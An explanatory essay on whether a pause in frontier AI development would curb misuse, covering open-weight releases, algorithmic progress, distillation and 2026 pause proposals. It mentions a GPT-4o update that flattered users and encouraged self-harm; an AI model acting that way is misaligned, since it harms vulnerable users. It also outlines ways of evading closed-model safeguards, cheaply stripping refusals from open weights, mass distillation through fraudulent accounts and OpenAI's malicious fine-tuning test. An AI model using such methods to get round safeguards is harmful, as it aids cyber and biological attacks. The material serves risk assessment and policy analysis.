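# Whether pausing frontier AI would reduce misuse, given open-weight models and algorithmic progress

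## Pauses, open weights and the compute behind AI capability

A pause in frontier AI development is a deliberate halt to, or temporary limit on, the training of AI models more capable than those that already exist. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and a small number of companies train nearly all of them. One reason people give for a pause is to reduce misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The concern is about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that let a model give substantial help with a given kind of serious harm. Working out why a novice's laboratory procedure keeps failing might qualify, but reciting a virology textbook doesn't, because people can already find the textbook in a library.

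Whether a pause reduces misuse depends on how long it delays a dangerous capability from reaching people who would misuse it. This delay need not match the length of the pause. If one company stops training for two years and a rival publishes an equally capable model on the day it would have published anyway, the delay is zero.

Defenders also care about preparation time, the period when they can use or study a capability before it appears in open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a pause delays both the capability's first appearance and its open-weight release by a year, defenders get no extra time to prepare.

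### How people get hold of a dangerous capability

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. With a closed model, the developer keeps this file on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented hardware, and modify it. A model can be open-weight even if the developer keeps the training data and code private.

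Misusing a closed model usually requires getting past its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people they catch. Determined users sometimes get around these measures by disguising a request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts, or posing as researchers. But the developer can monitor traffic, fix the weakness and, in the worst case, withdraw the model.

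Someone could also steal the weights from the developer's servers, by hacking or with an insider's help, and run the model without filters or monitoring. Stealing well-guarded weights takes resources, so a state intelligence service is better placed to do it than a lone extremist.

Downloading an open-weight model requires no deception and little money. The model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and a short round of further training can remove those refusals. The developer cannot monitor how people use the downloaded copies or recall them.

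A pause on new training changes none of this for models that already exist. People can keep trying to trick today's closed models, spies can keep trying to steal them, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. People can also find new uses for existing models. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicts major changes in the world even if capabilities froze at their present level. It cites Claude Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project. According to the essay, the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. An attacker who already had an equally able model could look for the same flaws during a pause.

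A pause's effect on a capability depends on which models already have it when the pause begins. If an open-weight model has it, the pause comes too late. If only closed models have it, the pause can still matter by slowing the developers who are trying to match them. Open-weight models currently reach a capability level months after the first closed model does, a delay called the open-weight lag. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers keep the lag short, and they can continue distilling for as long as the stronger model remains on sale. A pause can achieve more if no model has the capability yet, because it can then postpone both the capability's first appearance and the open-weight copy.

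### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Developers behind the frontier catch up partly by buying more hardware and partly because training a model of a given capability gets cheaper. The standard measure of the size of a training run is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a large run takes 10²⁵ FLOP or more. With the same methods and suitable data, more training compute generally produces a more capable model.

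The methods don't stay the same, though. Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Some authors call it software progress. To put hardware and methods on one scale, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and the model turns out to have a dangerous capability. If training becomes twice as efficient every year, it will be four times as efficient after two years. A new run of 10²⁵ FLOP will then have an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, measured by the methods of the starting year, and should produce a stronger model. A developer who only wants to match the old model will need a quarter of the original compute, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rate of catch-up algorithmic progress is the factor by which the minimum compute needed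 to match an already achieved capability falls each year. This example uses a factor of two to keep the arithmetic easy, but published estimates differ considerably.

If a capability first took C₀ operations and better methods divide that requirement by g each year, then after t years it takes C₀ / gᵗ. A developer with only a tenth of C₀ available can match the capability once gᵗ reaches 10, which takes about 3.3 years when g is two, without buying any more chips. Each year more organisations can reach the capability, and their number would keep growing even if the frontier stopped advancing, provided that somebody kept improving the methods and the improvements spread.

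### Three kinds of pause

Proposals for a pause differ in how much AI development they would stop. In a labs-only pause, the leading developers stop and others continue. These other developers keep their hardware and researchers, while the leading models they are trying to match stop improving. The pause would slow them only to the extent that their progress depends on the leaders' published ideas, staff hired from the leaders, and distillation of the leaders' models.

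A worldwide compute cap is an enforced limit on every developer's training compute that leaves algorithmic research unrestricted. It removes the most obvious weakness of the labs-only pause, because no developer may overtake the leaders by using more compute. But effective compute still rises as algorithms improve. In the example above, developers under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could reach an effective 4 × 10²⁵ within two years. The cap delays them, since they would get there sooner if they could also use more operations, but the ceiling on capability keeps rising for as long as the research continues.

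That research may also need fewer people than it used to. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speedups of real training runs, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and says that comparing models is more informative. Still, a compute cap would not stop people from using existing models to work on efficiency.

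A broader cap would add limits on algorithmic research, on chips or on the release of weights. Limits on research would slow the decline in the compute needed for a given capability, but they would be very hard to enforce because ideas spread through papers and people, and many experiments need only modest hardware. Limits on chips would reduce the compute that anyone could gather, including for a training run hidden from inspectors. A ban on releasing weights could stop people from downloading new models without restricting training, but it would not prevent theft or the evasion of safeguards.

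### The proposals under discussion

Three proposals from 2026 illustrate these designs. Their sponsors' main aim is to keep AI systems under human control, and protection against misuse is at most a secondary aim.

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend) can keep up. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic fears that small faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control of the models. It also mentions mass surveillance and manipulation tailored to each individual, but it treats these misuses as hazards of highly productive AI-run organisations, not as the case for a pause.

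The call does not currently bind anyone. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expects that it would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably paused too. One lab could pause immediately by itself, but Anthropic thinks this would do little beyond changing who is in the lead.

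This is a labs-only pause covering several countries, and the essay does not mention open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights would be a party to the agreement if its models were near enough to the frontier. One that trailed by some months might not be, and the essay does not define "near". Anthropic does recognize the general danger that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. For misuse, the developers just outside the agreement would matter most, because theirs are the models that people could download.

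In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who violate the pause or the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The pause would cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

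The pause is therefore a compute cap inside one country. Because its threshold is fixed in raw operations, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will fall below it as methods improve. The bill would also ban systems, regardless of compute, that have any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that one of these is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That is a misuse danger, since a person would be designing the weapon. The sponsors' leading argument, however, is about human control. In an interview with Cappelletti for *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders asked whether people really want a superintelligence that could act independently of human control.

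The prohibitions apply to any person or entity, and the sponsors' summary does not treat open-weight models separately, so an American company that publishes its weights would apparently have to stop like any other. The bill may also cover people who merely hold copies. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion article, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed traits. Read literally, "possess" would cover somebody with downloaded weights on a disk. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate AI research and hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. This breadth would make the bill better at reducing misuse than a halt to training alone, if the government could find the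 copies.

Foreign developers would be harder to restrain. A Chinese company could keep training and publishing models, and Americans could keep downloading them, legally or not. Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. In any case, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

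The newest proposal came on November 30, 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This differs from an ordinary pause because they also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman are concerned about loss of control, which they think would remain a danger even with perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

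A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Because perplexity is a property of the finished model, a limit on it would count gains from better training methods, which a compute cap misses, as well as gains from more hardware.

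The appeal is addressed to frontier labs and would bind only those that agreed to it. The limit would affect an open-weight developer behind the frontier only once its own models reached it. Because the limit concerns how far AI may exceed human ability, it could be well above the level at which a model helps a novice make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Labs could keep to the limit while open-weight models acquired both capabilities.

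## The view that pausing the frontier also slows those who copy it

Some supporters of a pause think stopping the leading developers would be enough, because the developers who publish weights depend on them. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, called for a law that stops frontier development and said this doesn't require banning open-weight models. danielms posts on the forum LessWrong and works at a company that serves open-weight models.

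The post is mainly about recursive self-improvement, which danielms considers the biggest danger from AI. Current open-weight models are not intelligent enough to start improving themselves and can't work unattended for long enough. Developers behind the frontier couldn't start the process with them either, because training and research take too much compute. Frontier companies' internal models are far better at AI research, and danielms thinks their lead is probably growing. Stopping a few companies would therefore remove the danger.

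Misuse requires a separate argument, because a gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers only needs a model that is good at hacking, not one that can design its own successor. An open-weight model could become that good through ordinary improvements, so a pause at the frontier protects the hospital only if it also slows those improvements.

The blogger Scott Alexander supplied part of the missing argument in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He was one of several people who objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to be open. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy run a frontier lab. Modern AI depends on large-scale training instead, and people who download a model today "can use it but not improve upon it".

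Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model, but few organisations have the chips, data and staff to make it more capable across the board. Publishing weights therefore adds many users but very few developers. The pace of open-weight progress depends on a small group of companies, most of them Chinese, and on how much they get from the frontier.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Anson Ho reported in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Yet open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. Ho described three ways to make up for having less compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models.

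Ho asked whether followers could catch up with the leaders. A method that helps everyone equally doesn't help them catch up, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold. But if the leaders pause, the same method narrows the gap, and criminals who download the followers' models get better ones than they had before.

The followers' own research would continue through a labs-only pause, and some of it is very good. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. It also invented group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that uses relatively little compute, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Ho thinks a shortage of chips encourages this kind of work, because a developer with little compute has more to gain from a risky idea and loses less when a training run fails.

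Chinese developers also learn from one another, which doesn't require American labs to keep advancing the frontier. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2 and advocates open models, described many labs building on their peers' innovations and deliberately sharing ideas. He said this spreads good methods faster than after-work gossip does in Silicon Valley.

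Even so, Ho doubts that the followers can find new methods faster than the leaders. Finding out whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, help more in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

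The biggest advances have come from the leaders as well. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict performance from compute, and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If a pause stopped the leaders' research, the followers would lose their main source of major advances. A cap on compute alone would let that research continue.

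### What followers copy

Copying can be quick even when the original developer publishes little. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's rough estimate needed about half the training compute.

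Reasoning models spread in the same way. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that o1 took ten times as much, though Ho calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

In both cases the followers knew that it could be done, which made a large effort worthwhile. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis from July 2026, suggests that Chinese models may have progressed rapidly of late partly because the frontier provides the general direction, which makes catching up easier. This is probably the best argument for expecting a pause to slow the followers. Without new demonstrations from the frontier, they would have to choose among many unproven ideas themselves and spend resources on the ones that failed.

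Developers who copy the frontier would still have every demonstration made before the pause. If a closed model can already find security flaws or troubleshoot a virology experiment, other developers know that such a model is possible and roughly what kind of training produces it. Judging by AlphaFold 2 and o1, they would need months to reproduce what had already been demonstrated. Researchers who left a paused company could also bring unpublished methods with them.

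It is hard to say how much copying contributes overall. Ho cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. That benefit is real but far too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute, though Ho admits that the measures aren't directly comparable. Copying also takes time, since even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

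MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Ho takes this as a sign that copying doesn't save them the cost of research. The amount of experimentation is also evidence against the view that they depend on the frontier, because companies that mostly copied methods from abroad would have less to test.

### What followers learn from the leaders' models

Ho finds the strongest evidence of dependence in distillation. In early 2025 DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Ho compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

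| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word). R1 has many more parameters in total, so the models in the first two rows differ in size more than their active parameter counts suggest. The 32-billion-parameter model keeps most of R1's ability on all three tests. The smallest model keeps most of it on MATH but scores only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

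According to Ho, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The saving seems to be larger for narrower skills. That raises the risk of misuse, because an attacker may need a model that is good at only one thing.

DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples for this, or 4 billion tokens. Ho believed that DeepSeek had also used R1's internal probabilities for each possible next token, which a closed model's customers can't see. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), however, DeepSeek simply fine-tuned the smaller models on text that R1 had written. If so, a rival with ordinary customer access could do much the same with a closed model, provided it could obtain the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI and Google hide.

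For broader abilities, Ho has only rough evidence. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, often ones that require a lot of factual knowledge.

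From these examples, Ho guesses that distillation lets a developer approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Ho calls the guess weak, and the examples measure different things, since one developer used fewer tokens and the other used fewer parameters.

Chinese developers have allegedly used this method on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three of them of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had harvested its models' outputs too.

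A larger allegation followed in June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated how many tokens the February figures represent. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from worked examples. Lambert thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax total could meaningfully improve a model, but he considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

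Anthropic reported that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that followers want the newest model available. During a pause, there would be no newer model to switch to.

But the old models would still be on sale, and distilling them could save a lot of compute. If training efficiency doubles every year, as in the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute needs about 3.3 years to catch up. If distillation cuts the requirement fourfold, which is one way to read Ho's "several-fold", the developer is short by a factor of 2.5 and needs about 1.3 years. Under a pause on training, developers could still save those two years on any capability that customers can already get from a closed model. To prevent this, the leaders would have to restrict access to their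 best models, as Ho notes they could.

Safeguards already restrict access to some abilities. Alexander mentions how readily Claude Fable refuses questions about biology, and a company collecting training data from it would presumably meet the same refusals. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted coding, tool use and long autonomous tasks, which are useful to both software companies and hackers. Distillation may therefore spread the means for cyberattacks faster than the means for biological attacks.

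A follower should gain less from distillation as it approaches its teacher's level. *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, published around June 2026 in Kevin Xu's newsletter Interconnected, goes further and argues that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher. Lambert disagrees. He points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Still, a follower that wants to go well beyond a paused frontier will have to make most of that progress without distillation.

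### What followers could do alone

Many people who build models think that outsiders exaggerate the importance of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big gains then come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A rival's outputs are of no use in that stage, according to the paper, because the model has to learn from its own attempts.

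The starting point isn't essential either. In the original R1 work, DeepSeek trained one version by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. This worked, though the process was less efficient and the model was a bit odd. A developer can also have a model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the correct answers. According to the Zyphra author, the hard parts are building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably, and developers have to solve those problems for themselves whether or not they distill.

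Lambert has also come to see distillation as less important. In mid-February 2026 he thought constant distillation from the strongest closed models likely explained much of the catch-up, though he already expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. Within weeks he was saying that it was not a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve after pre-training. By the summer, in *How distillation is used today*, he saw its impact declining further and thought it most useful when a developer moves into a new field where American models are far ahead.

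He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, have struggled to switch to the most capable models as sources, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Open-weight models can also be teachers, so open-weight developers could go on learning from one another even if every closed model disappeared. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling.

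They would also need a new source of expert data. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have specialists solve problems and write down their reasoning. The Zyphra author thinks China has plenty of suitable experts and could build such an industry quickly. Interconnected's author, who had just visited most of the leading Chinese labs, found no full-fledged industry of this kind. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and given up because the quality was poor.

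Interconnected nevertheless expects the end of distillation to be only a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Developers inside large technology groups need distillation less because they can draw on data from the rest of the business. The allegation against Alibaba weakens this distinction. Alibaba is such a group, but if Anthropic is right, it still obtained 28.8 million exchanges with Claude.

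Whether a longer pause delays the followers more depends on the kind of setback it causes. Building a data industry might delay them once, by some months, after which they would progress as before. A three-year pause would then delay them no more than a one-year pause. A long pause keeps adding delay only if the followers progress more slowly for as long as it lasts. Losing new demonstrations from the frontier could slow them in that way, but losing a convenient source of training data probably wouldn't.

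### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that open-weight developers can do a lot by themselves. When Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

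A few hundred billion tokens of Claude's answers can improve a model of this size, but they can't replace its pre-training, for which Moonshot had to assemble chips, text and engineers. The newest American models also came out too recently to have helped much. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 only 37 days earlier, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol seven days earlier. Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no part in K3's training.

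Older Claude models may have contributed to K3. Moonshot is one of the three companies named in Anthropic's February allegations, and the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to it covered coding, tool use and computer use, which are among the main skills Moonshot advertised in K3. K3 shows that Moonshot can carry out a very large training run, but we don't know how good the model would have been without any American models to learn from.

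Fable 5's late arrival also means that open-weight developers had yet to learn from it, and Lambert expects that it could help future open-weight models. If the frontier had stopped on the day K3 came out, Moonshot would have had a better model to learn from for its next release than it had for K3. It would also have had K3 itself, which matched Fable 5 at optimizing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run fast.

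### The missing estimate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much more slowly open-weight models would improve if the frontier stopped. Lambert doubts that even the effect of distillation alone can easily be expressed as a time gap. The July analysis of Chinese models looked for an unnatural speedup in their progress, which might mark the start of large-scale distillation. Chinese labs' scores on one popular index have risen faster than American labs' scores since about August to October 2025. But the analysis gives this little weight as an estimate, because the labs may have trained for the kinds of tests in the index and the comparison featured the two fastest-growing Chinese labs.

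The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. In May, Anthropic had written that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they ended both distillation and evasion of chip export controls. It didn't say how much of that lead would come from each. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, since its rivals are allegedly copying its models.

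This estimate assumes that the American frontier keeps moving. A follower that stays 12 to 24 months behind a moving frontier is progressing as fast as the frontier. So even without distillation or smuggled chips, Anthropic apparently expects Chinese developers to keep advancing. But they could still see what the leaders had achieved and copy the ideas behind it. Pausing the frontier would remove that help too, though no one has measured how much it speeds them up.

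## The view that pausing only the leading labs leaves misuse risk in place

Even if a pause at the frontier slowed open-weight developers, they would keep working, and people would keep using the models already published. Some supporters of a pause therefore think stopping only the leading labs would do little to reduce misuse.

Proponents of this view argue that anyone with a copy of a released model's weights can keep using its capabilities. They also argue that open-weight developers will probably match today's closed models within months, and that falling compute requirements will let more and more developers reach later capabilities. Pausing only the leading labs would not directly change any of this.

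Itay Knaan Harpaz (2026), in the LessWrong post *We need a hardware moratorium now*, argued that even if the frontier labs solved every safety problem they face, from aligning their models to screening their customers, that work would stop protecting people once an open-weight model reached the same capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want a global halt, mainly because they fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction.

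### Why a release can't be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss, websites could stop hosting it, which would make it harder to find, but nobody could reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

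Monitoring and account bans stop working too, because users no longer go through the developer. A developer can publish filtering software along with the weights, but users can leave it off. Researchers also struggle to find out who is using an open-weight model and for what, so they may not learn of the harm it does.

Open-weight models come with refusals, but further training can remove them cheaply. Knaan Harpaz cites researchers who did this to one of Meta's large Llama models in under an hour, for less than $2.50, without making it less capable. According to Casper and colleagues, people have published thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

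Some models have few safeguards to remove. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI regards these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it left GLM-5.2's refusals in place.

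### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually tested only whether an open-weight model refused unsafe requests as released.

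They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its scores on general tests held up. Then they trained it further in each field. For biology, they trained it to search the web while reasoning and to work through specialist material, some of which a novice probably couldn't have put together.

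The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse biology questions, to simulate an attacker who gets around a closed model's safeguards.

Four internal tests covered biology. A multiple-choice test measured tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down. ProtocolQA tested the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. A set of long-form questions covered the stages of creating a biological threat. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, used 52 procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that were not available online.

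The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and did worse on the other three tests. It scored above the human expert baseline on the long-form questions, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to do this. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

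The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and tested it on a separate professional-level set. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. They also tested gpt-oss and o3 on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Neither model completed any of them without hints.

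Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding web search. Those changes helped less with hacking because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks and web search was rarely useful for them. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and a few weeks of practice at hacking wouldn't fix such general problems.

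OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended heavily on a comparison with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, which are also open-weight models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best in biology, but not by much. It roughly equalled Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly beat R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. It was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench. On most tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without web search. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision.

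The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small and their tools basic, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

### What newer open-weight models can do

A developer who repeated the comparison now would find stronger rivals, at least in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps on about 20 machines and, by the institute's estimate, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as a leading closed model from the previous November.

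Kimi K3 did better a month later. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested on different networks. Still, no model in OpenAI's study finished any network unaided, and eleven months later an open-weight model could sometimes complete an attack that would take a skilled person 20 hours.

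K3 was well behind the best closed models, which reached step 28.5 on average. The gap was larger on ExploitBench, where a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can for each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models built one for about 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 built none.

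The Last Ones is also easier than a real target. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its builders deliberately left a way through, and the attacker starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms, so a pause can no longer keep that ability from anyone with the hardware to run K3.

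There is much less evidence on biology. In April 2026 the closed model GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts on SecureBio's static tests of biological knowledge, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the newest open-weight models. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were right.

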